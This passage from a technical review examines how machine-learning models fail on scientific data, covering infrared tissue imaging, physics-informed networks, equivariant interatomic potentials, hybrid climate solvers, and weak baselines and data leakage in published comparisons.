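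By this method the infrared network had an effective dimension of about 44 and the stained-slide network about 63. A second estimate gave 20 and 31, and a third gave 17.1 and 17.7. All three are lower for the infrared network, so none supports the suspicion that it was fitting noise in too many dimensions. When Oh and colleagues say the network collapses to "one-dimensional" predictions, they mean that it behaves like a program that reads a spectrum, which is a one-dimensional list of values. Its effective dimension is far above one.

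They rule out a shortage of capacity on similar grounds. The layers of the infrared network produced unusually similar outputs, and resetting whole layers to random weights harmed it less than it harmed the stained-slide network. A larger network of the same kind would probably have had even more layers that contributed little.

### Small tumours and misplaced confidence

If a tumour covers five per cent of a tile, the tile's average spectrum moves only five per cent of the way from healthy to cancerous. A network that behaves as if it averaged the tile should therefore miss small tumours. Consistent with this, when a tumour filled little of its tile, the infrared network detected it markedly less often than the stained-slide network did. This weakness matters for tasks such as finding a tiny metastasis in a lymph node. Maps of influential pixels also overlapped the tumour less often for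 the infrared network, although such maps are not always a reliable guide to what a network uses.

The infrared network was also less well calibrated. A well-calibrated network is right on 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 for infrared and 0.11 for stained slides. Oh and colleagues tried 11 methods of finding the most uncertain tiles, which hospitals could pass to a pathologist. With every method, setting those tiles aside improved calibration less for the infrared network than for the stained-slide network. Unfamiliar tissue often differs from familiar tissue in the shape of its glands rather than in its overall chemistry, and a network that has not learned shapes is unlikely to detect the difference.

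### Standard remedies

Machine-learning researchers have many methods for making networks rely on better features. Oh and colleagues tried 19 methods and newer architectures on the infrared tiles, and then several ways of using the generated stained images. The table gives a selection.

| Method | What it does | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Baseline | 76.4% |
| Swin v2 | Replaces ResNet-50 with a transformer | 77.3% |
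| ConvNeXt | Replaces it with a newer convolutional network | 78.9% |
| V-REx | Penalises uneven errors across artificially altered versions of the data | 79.1% |
| Colour jitter | Adds small random changes to each band | 79.7% |
| SiFeR | Stops early layers from predicting the label by themselves | 80.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Trains a second network with double weight on the first one's mistakes | 80.4% |
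| Fine-tuning | Starts from a network trained on generated stained images | 78.3% |
| Multitask training | Learns to classify and to draw the stained image together | 83.2% |
| Late fusion | Joins the final features of an infrared and a generated-stain network | 84.7% |

All 19 methods raised the average score, by 0.1 to 4.0 points, but none reached the 83.2 per cent achieved with the generated stained images. Oh and colleagues call the gains limited. That slightly understates the gain from Just Train Twice, which closed more than half of the gap, although the top score among 19 methods usually somewhat overstates how good that method is.

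Their explanation for the shortfall is also the best support for the claim that these methods are tuned to photographs. In photographs, the easy cue that misleads a network is often irrelevant, such as the grass behind a cow, so a method can suppress it without much loss. In infrared images, the easy cue is the chemical signal, so a method that suppresses it removes information the network needs, while one that suppresses it too gently brings no improvement. With colour jitter, for example, small random changes to the bands helped, even though they falsify the chemical measurement, but larger changes made the network worse. Two other methods failed completely in their original form and worked only after Oh and colleagues softened them.

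Late fusion did best, but it uses two networks instead of one and beat the generated stained images alone by only 1.5 points. Oh and colleagues believe there is more to gain, because the infrared network was right on about six per cent of tiles that the stained-slide network got wrong. Any two networks with different errors would produce some of that effect. Training a second stained-slide network with another random seed would show how much.

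Multitask training used the same patients and needed only the infrared image at test time, yet it performed as well as using generated stained images. A convolutional network can evidently learn tissue structure from infrared data when its training objective requires it. In terms of domain alignment, the misfit therefore seems to lie more in the objective than in convolution. However, multitask training requires a stained version of every training image, and many scientific measurements have no such familiar counterpart.

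### Fourteen patients

The accuracy figures are less certain than they look. Oh and colleagues give the stained-slide score with an interval of 3.9 points either way in one table and 5.0 in another. Even with the narrower interval, the 95 per cent range for stained slides (80.0 to 87.8 per cent) slightly overlaps the one for infrared (71.4 to 81.4 per cent). This overlap alone does not make the difference doubtful, because both networks were tested on the same splits, and a hard split tends to lower both scores. The AUROC intervals do not overlap.

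The more serious weakness is that all 15 splits draw on the same 14 patients. Each test set contains about four of them, so a patient appears in between four and five test sets on average, and one patient with unusual tissue can affect several of the 15 results. Repeating the splits shows how much the score depends on which of these patients the network trains on, but much less about patients at another hospital. Having thousands of tiles does not make up for having so few patients, because tiles from one patient resemble each other. The uncertainty is also too large to rank the remedies, because Just Train Twice and ConvNeXt differ by only 1.5 points, with intervals of five or six points either way.

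Studies in this field often have few patients. *IR Spectroscopy and Linear Support Vector Machine Analysis of Colorectal Liver Metastasis* (Coe, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses 756,096 spectra from only seven patients. The researchers tested their classifier on one patient at a time and, because they had so few patients, focused mainly on the physical chemistry of the spectra.

The labels could also favour the stained slides, because experts derived them from the stained images, which pathologists are trained to read. If a tumour was visible in infrared but not in the stain, the infrared network would be marked wrong for finding it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the patterns the experts used are also present in the infrared images, as the generated stains show. That explains why the infrared network could have done better, but not how much of the 7.5-point gap comes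 from the labels. Labels based on what later happened to the patient would avoid the problem. *Deep Learning and Infrared Imaging Advance Prognosis in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (ADAPT Centre, 2025) reports that researchers at the centre, in Ireland, have trained infrared models on such outcomes to predict recurrence and response to treatment.

Training was also short, at 1,000 steps of 64 tiles, so the network saw each training tile only nine or ten times. Because simplicity bias concerns what a network learns first, a natural check is whether the infrared network learns more about shapes with longer training.

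### When spatial context does help

Another infrared imaging study of prostate cancer appears to have found the opposite. O'Leary, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-spectral deep learning for prostate cancer tissue classification in infrared spectroscopy*, compared a range of networks and found that those using a wider area around each point performed better. The best was a modified vision transformer, a general architecture developed for photographs.

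Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels. O'Leary and colleagues classified individual pixels, which gave them far more labels per image than one per tile. The network then keeps learning from pixels near the edge of a tumour or in ambiguous tissue after it has fitted the easy ones, and it can no longer come close to fitting all the labels from the spectrum alone. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has yet trained the same network on the same tissue with both kinds of label.

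Work on breast tissue gives this case some support. The review *Medical hyperspectral imaging* describes a study of 42 patients that compared a classifier that used only spectra with a U-Net, a convolutional network that also uses the surrounding tissue. The two performed about equally well on tissue whose labels were certain. On whole samples, which also include tissue with uncertain labels, the U-Net was significantly better, especially for tumours.

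Label density cannot be the whole explanation. In *Dimensionality reduction for deep learning in infrared microscopy*, Müller, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2023) studied 200 samples of colon tissue, half of them with cancer. Much like Oh and colleagues, they had only one label per region, but they concluded that their network relied mainly on spatial information. Their main evidence is that the network classified 96.8 per cent of the test regions correctly with all 427 wavelengths, and still 95.4 per cent with only 16 wavelengths chosen at random.

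This evidence is weaker than it appears. Sixteen wavelengths are still more than the ten that Oh and colleagues used, and neighbouring wavelengths carry much the same information. A network can do without most of the spectrum and still depend heavily on the rest. Müller and colleagues also shuffled the pixels within each tile, which destroys all shapes but keeps every spectrum. The network could no longer locate the tumour, but it still classified whole regions well. The spectra were enough to detect a tumour in a region, as they nearly were in the prostate tiles, but locating it required the arrangement of the tissue. Training also favoured learning that arrangement, because the loss requires the network to mark a limited part of each cancerous region.

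Image resolution may matter too. In *Leveraging Mid-infrared Spectroscopic Imaging and Deep Learning for Tissue Subtype Classification*, Gajjela, Brun and Mankar (2022) recorded ovarian tissue in only five infrared bands but in enough detail to see inside cells. They outperformed methods that used up to 235 bands and coarser images. Oh and colleagues reduced their images to about 4 micrometres per pixel because this improved the results for both kinds of image. At that resolution a cell nucleus covers only a few pixels, so the images lost some detail that a network could have learned from.

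Together, these studies make it hard to argue that general architectures cannot handle infrared images. The failure that Oh and colleagues found seems to need a strong spectral signal, coarse labels and perhaps few patients. They accept that it is not universal, and expect other types of data to produce other failures. Simplicity bias is also not unique to scientific data, since it first showed up starkly in digits and photographs. Their experiment does establish that a standard training recipe can leave much of an expensive measurement unused, and that common remedies may not fix this.

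The study does not settle the dispute with the defenders of scale, because all its networks learned from the same few patients and none was a large model pretrained on infrared images. Training on more varied patients might expose the features that fit only some of them. But if the labels stayed as coarse, the spectrum alone might equally remain nearly sufficient to predict them, and the network might not improve. An experiment that varied the number of patients and the density of the labels separately could distinguish between these possibilities.

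A simple check for this failure is to train a classifier on spectra alone and compare it with the full network. *AI-Enhanced Hyperspectral Imaging for Intraoperative Detection of Low-Grade Glioma* (2026) includes such a classifier alongside its convolutional networks for finding brain tumours during surgery. Researchers can also run the reverse check by cutting down the spectrum. O'Leary and colleagues passed the spectra through a bottleneck of 16 features and found almost no effect on any of their networks, even one that used no spatial information. They infer that this kind of tissue classification depends on a small set of spectral features, which makes it a poor benchmark for networks meant to exploit the whole spectrum. A high score on such an easy spectral task would be weak evidence that a specialised design such as *DisentangleFormer* (2025), which processes spatial and channel information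 in separate streams, makes better use of the spectrum.

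## Building physical laws into the model

If standard architectures make the wrong assumptions about scientific data, one remedy is to build in better ones. Scientists often know a law that every correct answer must obey. In the epidemic model, for example, the susceptible S, the infected I and the recovered R always add up to the population N. There are three ways to impose such a law on a network.

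- A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss, such as (S + I + R − N)². The network can still break the law, but doing so raises the loss.
- A hard constraint makes violations impossible. The network predicts only S and I, and the program computes R as N − S − I.
- A hybrid keeps the epidemic equations and a conventional solver. A network supplies only what nobody can write down, such as how the transmission rate changes when people become cautious.

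Hard constraints can be very simple, like the step in ECMWF's AIFS that sets negative rainfall to zero.

### A penalty for breaking the equation

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, uses a soft constraint to solve a differential equation. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed how badly this can go with one of the simplest equations in physics, the convection equation:

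∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

It describes a pattern u, such as the concentration of dye in a stream, that travels at speed β without changing shape. If the pattern starts as sin x on a loop of length 2π, the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The network takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û. It receives no examples of the solution after the start. Training minimises

mean (û(x, 0) − sin x)² + λ · mean (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² + mean (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))²

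The first term compares the network's output with the starting pattern. The second measures how far the output is from satisfying the equation at randomly chosen points, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The third penalizes any mismatch between the two ends of the loop.

This worked for slow waves. Above β = 10, the relative error approached 100 per cent, the same as for a network that always outputs zero. Adjusting λ did not solve the problem. The network was big enough to represent the solution, because it reached a good one when Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained it differently. They attribute the failure to the penalty, which made the loss more rugged as β rose, so that training got stuck. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) supports this with a related equation, where a network reproduced the exact solution when trained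 on it but failed when trained on the equation.

A simplified calculation shows how speed can cause the trouble. Suppose the network can output only waves of the form a·sin(x − ct), with an adjustable height a and speed c. With λ = 1 the loss is

½(1 − a)² + ½a²(β − c)²

and for a given c the best height is a = 1/(1 + (β − c)²). Let training start at c = 0. If β = 1, the best height is ½, and the loss still falls noticeably as c moves towards 1. If β = 30, the best height is 1/901. The wave is now almost flat, and a flat line satisfies the convection equation at any speed, so the gradient that should move c towards 30 is almost 7,000 times weaker than in the slow case. A real network is more flexible than this. The one that Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained could match the early part of the wave but lost it later.

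Two remedies reduced the error. The first is to train the model on a problem with a low speed, β, then raise the speed in small steps, starting each round of training from the previous weights. At β = 30, this cut the error from 90 to 2 per cent. The second is to solve the equation over a short stretch of time and use the solution at the end as the starting point for the next stretch. This cut the error from 51 to 1.2 per cent for an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion.

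Later work has reduced these failures further. *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) cut the error at β = 30 from 57 to 9 per cent. The starting pattern in that test was 1 + sin x, for which a flat line at 1 would have an error of 58 per cent, so the ordinary PINN had probably failed to learn the wave at all. Training has improved, but the convection equation already has a simple exact solution. A soft constraint is more attractive when a scientist has an equation and a few measurements, and wants to use the equation to fill the gaps in the data.

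### Turning a molecule around

Hard constraints are common in chemistry and materials science, where networks called interatomic potentials replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations. These networks compute the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. If the whole group rotates, the energy must stay the same and the forces must rotate with it. The forces f at positions x must therefore satisfy f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g. A network that always satisfies this is equivariant.

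A designer can guarantee that a network respects rotational symmetry by giving it only distances and angles, which do not change when the molecule rotates. A more flexible method passes vectors and more complicated directional quantities from layer to layer, using only operations that keep them rotating with the molecule.

The alternative is to let the network learn the symmetry from rotated copies of the training examples, as AlphaFold 3 does. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies this takes if the energy can change noticeably over 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 200 square ångströms, so about 20,000 orientations cover it, which is feasible with a large dataset. Learning that the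 energy does not depend on the order in which 30 neighbouring atoms are listed would take 30! copies, a number with 33 digits, so almost every modern design builds that symmetry in.

Networks that learn rotation symmetry learn it only approximately. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored many current models on this symmetry. Those with built-in equivariance scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000, while the unconstrained ones scored close to zero. The test must be strict, because the low scorers include the PET family, and a PET model is among the most accurate on a standard materials benchmark.

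### Forces that do not come from an energy

The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the energy, f = −∂V/∂r, so it points towards lower energy. Most interatomic potentials compute V and differentiate it. Some predict the forces directly, which is two to three times faster, but the predicted forces may not be the negative gradient of any energy.

Suppose a force always pushes an atom to the right, with a strength equal to the atom's height y. Move the atom anticlockwise around a square with sides of length 1, starting at the bottom left:

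1. Along the bottom, y is 0, so the force does no work.
2. Up the right-hand side, the force is at right angles to the motion and again does no work.
3. Back along the top, the atom moves against a force of strength 1 and loses one unit of energy.
4. Down the left-hand side, the force does no work.

The atom is back where it started but has lost one unit of energy. If it goes round the other way, it gains one unit per lap. No energy function V can produce this force, because V has a single value at the starting corner. Forces derived from an energy function are conservative, meaning their total work over any closed path, ∮ f·dr, is zero.

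In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) took one molecule in simulated liquid water around a closed path, rotating and deforming it before returning it to its original position. The net work was zero to within rounding error for the conservative models, but not for four models that predict forces directly.

| Model with direct forces | Asymmetry λ | Work over the loop (meV) |
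|---|---|---|
| PET-NC | 0.004 | 132 |
| ORB | 0.015 | 15 |
| Equiformer | 0.017 | −241 |
| SOAP-BPNN-NC | 0.032 | −410 |

For comparison, the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV. The asymmetry λ (unrelated to the PINN's penalty weight) tests whether the forces come from an energy, without needing a path. If they do, a small movement of atom A changes the force on atom B by as much as an equally small movement of B changes the force on A. λ is 0 if this always holds, and 1 if no part of the force comes from an energy.

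A simulation follows the atoms for millions of steps, so these errors can build up. In a simulation of water that should have kept a constant energy, PET-NC heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). ORB heated it about ten times as fast, even though ORB had the smallest work over the loop, so a single loop is a poor guide to stability. ORB is also a general-purpose model, whereas PET-NC was trained on water.

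Simulations often include a thermostat, an algorithm that corrects the atoms' speeds, and this can hide the problem. A strong thermostat acting on each atom kept the water at the right temperature but slowed diffusion about fivefold, which cancels the time saved by direct forces. A gentler thermostat controlled only the atoms' total kinetic energy. With this thermostat and the ORB model, the average temperature was within one degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

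Enforcing conservation also made the forces more accurate. Trained on the same water data, the direct version of PET had force errors about 30 per cent higher than the conservative one, though Bigi and colleagues note that the gap can close on larger datasets. They recommend using both kinds of force. Their scheme uses direct forces for most steps and corrects them with conservative forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the mixed simulation took only about 20 per cent longer than one with direct forces alone.

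Even a model with conservative forces, which are derived from an energy, can fail to conserve energy in simulations if that energy is not smooth. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) describes such a model, which uses a list of each atom's nearest neighbours, up to a fixed number. When one neighbour replaces another on the list, the computed energy changes abruptly. A smooth version of the list fixed the problem. Energy conservation also depends on training. In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), an incompletely trained model's energy drifted more than a hundred times as fast as that of a fully trained model with the same architecture.

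### Does symmetry still pay at scale?

Sutton's argument predicts that general networks will overtake those with built-in knowledge once they have enough computing power. Researchers can test this by training both kinds of network with increasing amounts of computation C and fitting the test loss to

L = F / C^γ

The constrained network's advantage stays proportionally constant if the constraint only lowers F, but grows if the constraint raises γ. Sutton's prediction holds only if the constrained network has the lower γ.

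Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained a standard transformer and an equivariant one to predict how rigid objects fall and collide. Across budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard one's. Its γ was 0.236, against 0.268 for the standard transformer. If these figures are exact, the standard transformer would catch up at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. But the confidence intervals overlap, so it may never catch up.

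Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With few examples, the equivariant network was far ahead, but adding randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored copies let the standard one catch up after thousands of passes through the data. However, graphics processors run standard transformers more efficiently, so two networks with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time. Both networks also contained physical knowledge, since each predicted object was made to move as a rigid body, which improved the results substantially.

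Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much larger effect with interatomic potentials trained on up to 34 million examples. An unconstrained network had a γ of 0.14, and eSEN, an equivariant network with detailed directional information, had 0.40. Ten times the computation reduces the first network's loss by 28 per cent and the second's by 60 per cent. The ranking stayed the same when they measured training time instead of operations. They also tried a soft constraint, a penalty for breaking rotation symmetry, which left γ unchanged and multiplied the computation per example by six.

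This is the best evidence against Sutton's prediction, but symmetry alone cannot explain it. EGNN, another exactly equivariant network, uses only simple arrows and reached a γ of only 0.17. Giving eSEN finer directional information raised its γ further, although it was already equivariant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from how richly a network represents directions, and an unconstrained network might achieve a similarly rich representation in another way. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also used only models that fit on one graphics processor, and they left out ordinary transformers because training them was unstable.

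Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues used a transformer, PET, without built-in rotation symmetry. With 730 million weights, it scored 0.924 on the main measure of a benchmark for finding stable materials, against 0.925 for eSEN. On a set of molecules, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, though probably about the same total computation. This shows that a large network can perform well without exact rotation symmetry, but a comparison at one size does not show which network improves faster with size.

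Bigi and colleagues still built some physics into PET, which is symmetric under shifting and reordering the atoms. They first trained it to predict forces directly, to save time, and then switched to forces derived from an energy, because direct forces still gave unreliable predictions of crystal vibrations. A model can learn rotation symmetry easily, and averaging over rotated copies easily restores it afterwards. Energy conservation is harder to learn and to restore, so the case for building it in is much stronger.

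### When the built-in assumption is wrong

A constraint built into a model can rule out the correct answer. Most interatomic potentials ignore atoms beyond a cutoff distance, which makes large simulations feasible and usually causes little error. In *MatCalc*, Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models on 17 properties of materials, including the energy of grain boundaries, the surfaces where differently oriented crystals meet. Two of the models had a cutoff of 5 ångströms, but the nearest atoms in caesium are 5.33 ångströms apart. Each caesium atom therefore had no neighbours within the cutoff, and both models gave an energy of zero for all ten caesium boundaries.

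In seven metals, the same two models also failed on certain boundaries where the atoms do have neighbours. At these boundaries, the stacking order of the atomic layers reverses. Within the cutoff, each atom has the same number of neighbours at the same distances as in a perfect crystal, but one adjacent layer is rotated by 60 degrees. The models represent directions too coarsely to distinguish this rotation, so they compute a boundary energy of zero when the layers have their normal spacing. More training data cannot help, because the models represent the boundary and the perfect crystal identically. These failures barely affect the average error over all grain boundaries, so an overall score would not reveal them.

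A correct constraint does not protect a model from bad data. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of MACE, an equivariant architecture with conservative forces, on how strongly oxygen and similar molecules stick to eight metals. One version had an average error of 0.27 electronvolts and another 4.66, although they differed mainly in their training data. In the worse version's training data, the energies of these metals were corrected only when oxygen or fluorine was present. The model still conserved energy, but the energy it had learned was wrong, and oxygen atoms placed on nickel drifted away from the surface.

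PINNs can fail in a similar way. If the true wave speed is 30 and the scientist enters 27, a perfectly trained network produces a wave that is almost half a wavelength behind by t = 1, so its crests lie near the true troughs. Its relative error is about 200 per cent, twice that of a flat line. The penalty is still zero, because the network satisfies the equation the scientist entered. Only measurements of the real system can expose the mistake. *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?* (2026) proposes a check that scientists can run after training when they suspect that the equation is wrong.

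Exact symmetry can also be inconvenient when it is correct. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues gave the example of a titanium crystal structure that is unstable at low temperature but perfectly symmetric, so every force in it is zero. If the model is equivariant, a search for a more stable structure that starts from this one never leaves it. Small symmetry errors in PET moved the atoms towards a more stable arrangement. A researcher can get the same result from an equivariant model by shifting the atoms slightly at the start.

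### Solvers with learned parts and "Big AI"

Hybrids avoid some of these problems by leaving the known equations to a conventional solver. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues at Google, 2024) describes NeuralGCM, an atmospheric model that computes large-scale air movements with such a solver. At each step, a network adds the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. The solver is differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a small change in the network's weights alters the final forecast. This let the developers train the network inside the complete model and, as with the AIFS, over many steps at a time.

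NeuralGCM competes with purely data-driven models on forecasts of up to ten days, and it can simulate several decades of climate when given sea-surface temperatures. However, it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. The fluid equations would still hold in a much warmer world, but what the network learned about clouds from past weather might not.

Hybrids have the practical advantage that engineers can test the learned part separately. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) gives the example of turbulence models, where researchers check a learned component on standard flows before adding it to the full solver. A large network that handles the whole calculation has no natural point for this kind of check.

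In *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, Coveney and Highfield (2025) argue for making physics central to all AI. Their proposal, "Big AI", combines hard constraints, hybrid models and error estimates as strict as those engineers require for simulations. They also want each parameter to represent a physical quantity. For the next few years, they propose benchmarks that compare physics-informed models with purely data-driven ones. Their longer-term plans include analogue and quantum computers, partly because digital computers round numbers, which can badly distort calculations of chaotic systems.

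Coveney and Highfield present an argument and a research plan, but no new experiments. They rate physics-informed AI as highly interpretable and good at handling uncertainty, but building in a physical law does not by itself provide either strength. For example, MACE and eSEN obey exact symmetries, yet most of their weights have no more physical meaning than those of PET. They also claim that AI forecasts the weather less well than physics-based models. The AIFS results contradict this for average forecasts, but not for record-breaking extremes. Coveney and Highfield concede that their approach needs well-understood equations and scales less easily than pure machine learning.

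The experiments support a more selective approach than Big AI. Building in a law makes most sense when the law is exact, when data are scarce, or when small violations accumulate, as they do in long molecular simulations. A large model with plenty of data can do without built-in rotation symmetry, and enforcing it can slow training on current hardware. Built-in approximations, such as a cutoff distance, need testing on cases where they might fail, because the network cannot learn to correct for them.

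## The case that weak evaluation hides the failures

Defenders of scale and supporters of built-in physics both rely on published comparisons between models. The third explanation is that many of those comparisons are faulty. A network can look good because it was compared with a weak alternative, or because information about the test answers leaked into its training. A badly chosen score can also make a useful network look worthless.

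### Speed-ups over slow solvers

Much of the evidence comes from fluid dynamics, where researchers train surrogate models to replace conventional solvers. A solver divides the fluid into cells and computes the flow step by step. More cells make it more accurate but slower. Dozens of papers have reported networks that do the same job tens, thousands or even a million times faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed these claims using two rules for a fair comparison:

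- The two methods must have either the same accuracy or the same running time.
- The conventional method must be an efficient one for the equation in question.

Suppose a solver simulates a two-dimensional flow on an 800 × 800 grid in 512 seconds, with an error of 0.05 per cent. A researcher trains a network on the solver's output, and the network produces a flow in 1 second with an error of 3.2 per cent. The researcher's paper reports a 512-fold speed-up.

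But the researcher could have run the solver on a coarser grid. Halving the number of cells in each direction leaves a quarter as many cells and permits time steps twice as long, so the solver runs eight times faster. With a common type of solver, the error grows fourfold.

| Grid | Running time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 800 × 800 | 512 s | 0.05% |
| 400 × 400 | 64 s | 0.2% |
| 200 × 200 | 8 s | 0.8% |
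| 100 × 100 | 1 s | 3.2% |

On the coarsest grid, the solver is as fast and as accurate as the network, so the network offers no speed-up. If a better algorithm reaches the same error in 0.1 seconds, the network takes ten times as long as the method an expert would have chosen.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers, available by April 2023, that compared the speed or computing requirements of a network with those of a conventional solver. Of these, 76 claimed that the network did better. Sixty of the 76 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule for fair comparison, and two more may have done so. The remaining 14 tended to show smaller gains. Judging whether a solver is efficient takes expertise, so McGreivy and Hakim asked the researchers whose work they had assessed to point out mistakes. They received 15 replies, six of which disagreed, and changed seven entries in their tables as a result.

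They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. The table shows six of these, including three that involve neural operators. These networks map one function to another, such as initial conditions to a later flow field.

| Trained model | Problem | Original claim | Against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | Fluid flow, 2D | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
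| DeepONet (neural operator) | Convection, 1D | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | Burgers' equation (shock waves), 1D | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Flow solver with learned parts | Fluid flow, 2D | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Learned rules for coarse grids | Burgers' equation, 1D | 4 to 8 times fewer grid values | 2 to 4 times fewer |
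| Network for Poisson's equation (pressure) | 2D | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The conventional solver performed better in seven of the ten cases. The Fourier neural operator still outperformed the solver, but it ran on a GPU while the solver ran on a laptop CPU.

These ten papers were not a random sample. Most were highly cited and dealt with simple problems in one or two dimensions, for which researchers have spent decades refining fast methods. According to McGreivy's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations, responded that networks might do better on complex industrial problems, a claim the replications do not test.

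Even a fair speed-up has to repay the cost of building the network. McGreivy and Hakim calculate the number of runs N at which it breaks even from

C_data + C_train + N·t/s = N·t

where C_data and C_train are the time spent on generating data and on training, t is the solver's time per run at equal accuracy, and s is the speed-up. Suppose a network really is five times faster than a solver that takes 1 second. If the training data took 1,000 runs of 512 seconds and training took another 88,000 seconds, the total is 600,000 seconds. Each run saves 0.8 seconds, so the network pays for itself after 750,000 runs.

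### Failures that nobody publishes

McGreivy and Hakim also examined 232 abstracts of papers in this area that reported results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. This could mean that the networks nearly always work, so McGreivy and Hakim looked at a method whose users must have known it was slow.

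This method, the physics-informed neural network (PINN), usually takes hours or days where a conventional solver takes minutes at most. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 60 PINN papers whose authors all used a conventional solver to check accuracy, so they must have noticed the difference in speed. Only 8 per cent of these papers compared speeds in the abstract, and only 12 per cent compared them anywhere. Among the 76 papers that claimed the network outperformed a conventional solver, 80 per cent compared speeds in the abstract.

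McGreivy and Hakim consider this evidence of reporting bias, but not proof of it. Some PINN researchers may have had goals other than speed, although most of the sampled papers were about making PINNs faster. As a doctoral student, McGreivy himself could not get PINNs to work on fairly simple plasma equations, and he reported this only on a poster at an obscure conference.

Opinion has shifted since then. According to McGreivy, researchers now widely accept that PINNs generally cannot compete with conventional solvers on fully specified equations, though they still disagree about using PINNs to infer unknown quantities from measurements. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google had independently reached similar conclusions, said the review summed up why he had moved on to weather and climate. The 79 per cent figure covers papers up to April 2023, and the share may have changed since.

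### Test answers that leak into training

Even a comparison with a strong baseline can mislead if the test is compromised. In data leakage, information about the test cases reaches the model during training and inflates its score. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites 20 papers that found leakage in a total of 329 studies across 17 fields. The list later grew to 648 studies in 30 fields. Leakage is therefore widespread, but these counts don't measure how common it is, because they come from researchers who went looking for errors.

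Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, in three groups:

- Researchers do not properly separate the training and test data. They may have no test set at all, leave copies of the same case in both parts, or use the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose input features before splitting it.
- The model receives an input that gives the answer away. For example, a model meant to detect high blood pressure may receive a list of the patient's medicines, including drugs for high blood pressure.
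- The test does not match the scientific question. Researchers may train a model on later events and test it on earlier ones, put samples from one patient in both parts, or leave out the difficult cases.

Choosing features before splitting the data into training and test sets is an easy mistake. Suppose a researcher has 50 patients and 10,000 measurements of each, all noise. By chance, some measurements will match the diagnosis quite well. If the researcher picks those measurements and only then splits the patients, the measurements will also match in the test set, because the researcher used those patients to select them. The model will appear to work but would do no better than guessing on new patients.

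Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined several papers reporting that complex machine-learning models predicted civil war better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All of those results depended on leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were not substantially better. Nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a "model info sheet" in which they argue, for each type of leakage, that their study does not have it.

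### Foundation models against small, tuned models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, noticed that developers of such models in scientific fields often compared them only with each other. They therefore tested small, carefully tuned models trained only on data from the task at hand in genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting.

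For genomics and satellite images, they automated the tuning. Their program starts from standard convolutional networks and adjusts each layer's filter size and the spacing of the points the filter covers. It then tunes the training settings and keeps the network that does best on validation data. The table shows some of the results on 18 genomics tasks.

| Model | Weights | DNA letters in pretraining | Average score |
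|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned convolutional network | Up to 10.5 million | None | 0.761 |
| Caduceus-PH, the best foundation model | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, largest multispecies version | 2.5 billion | 174 billion | 0.697 |
| Standard convolutional network (wide ResNet) | 2.0 million | None | 0.694 |

The tuning made the difference, since the standard network scored below four of the foundation models. But the comparison may be unfair to the foundation models. The program could choose a different network for each task, whereas Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' scores from an earlier publication and assumed that the developers had done their best. Adapting the foundation models more carefully might narrow the gap.

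On satellite images, the tuned networks matched the latest foundation models at classification. They were not competitive on time series, so Xu and colleagues turned to linear autoregression, a century-old method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. A previous benchmark had found that autoregression performed poorly, but had limited it to five earlier values. With up to 512 values, it matched or beat every open-source foundation model on a standard set of forecasting tasks, using at least 10,000 times fewer parameters.

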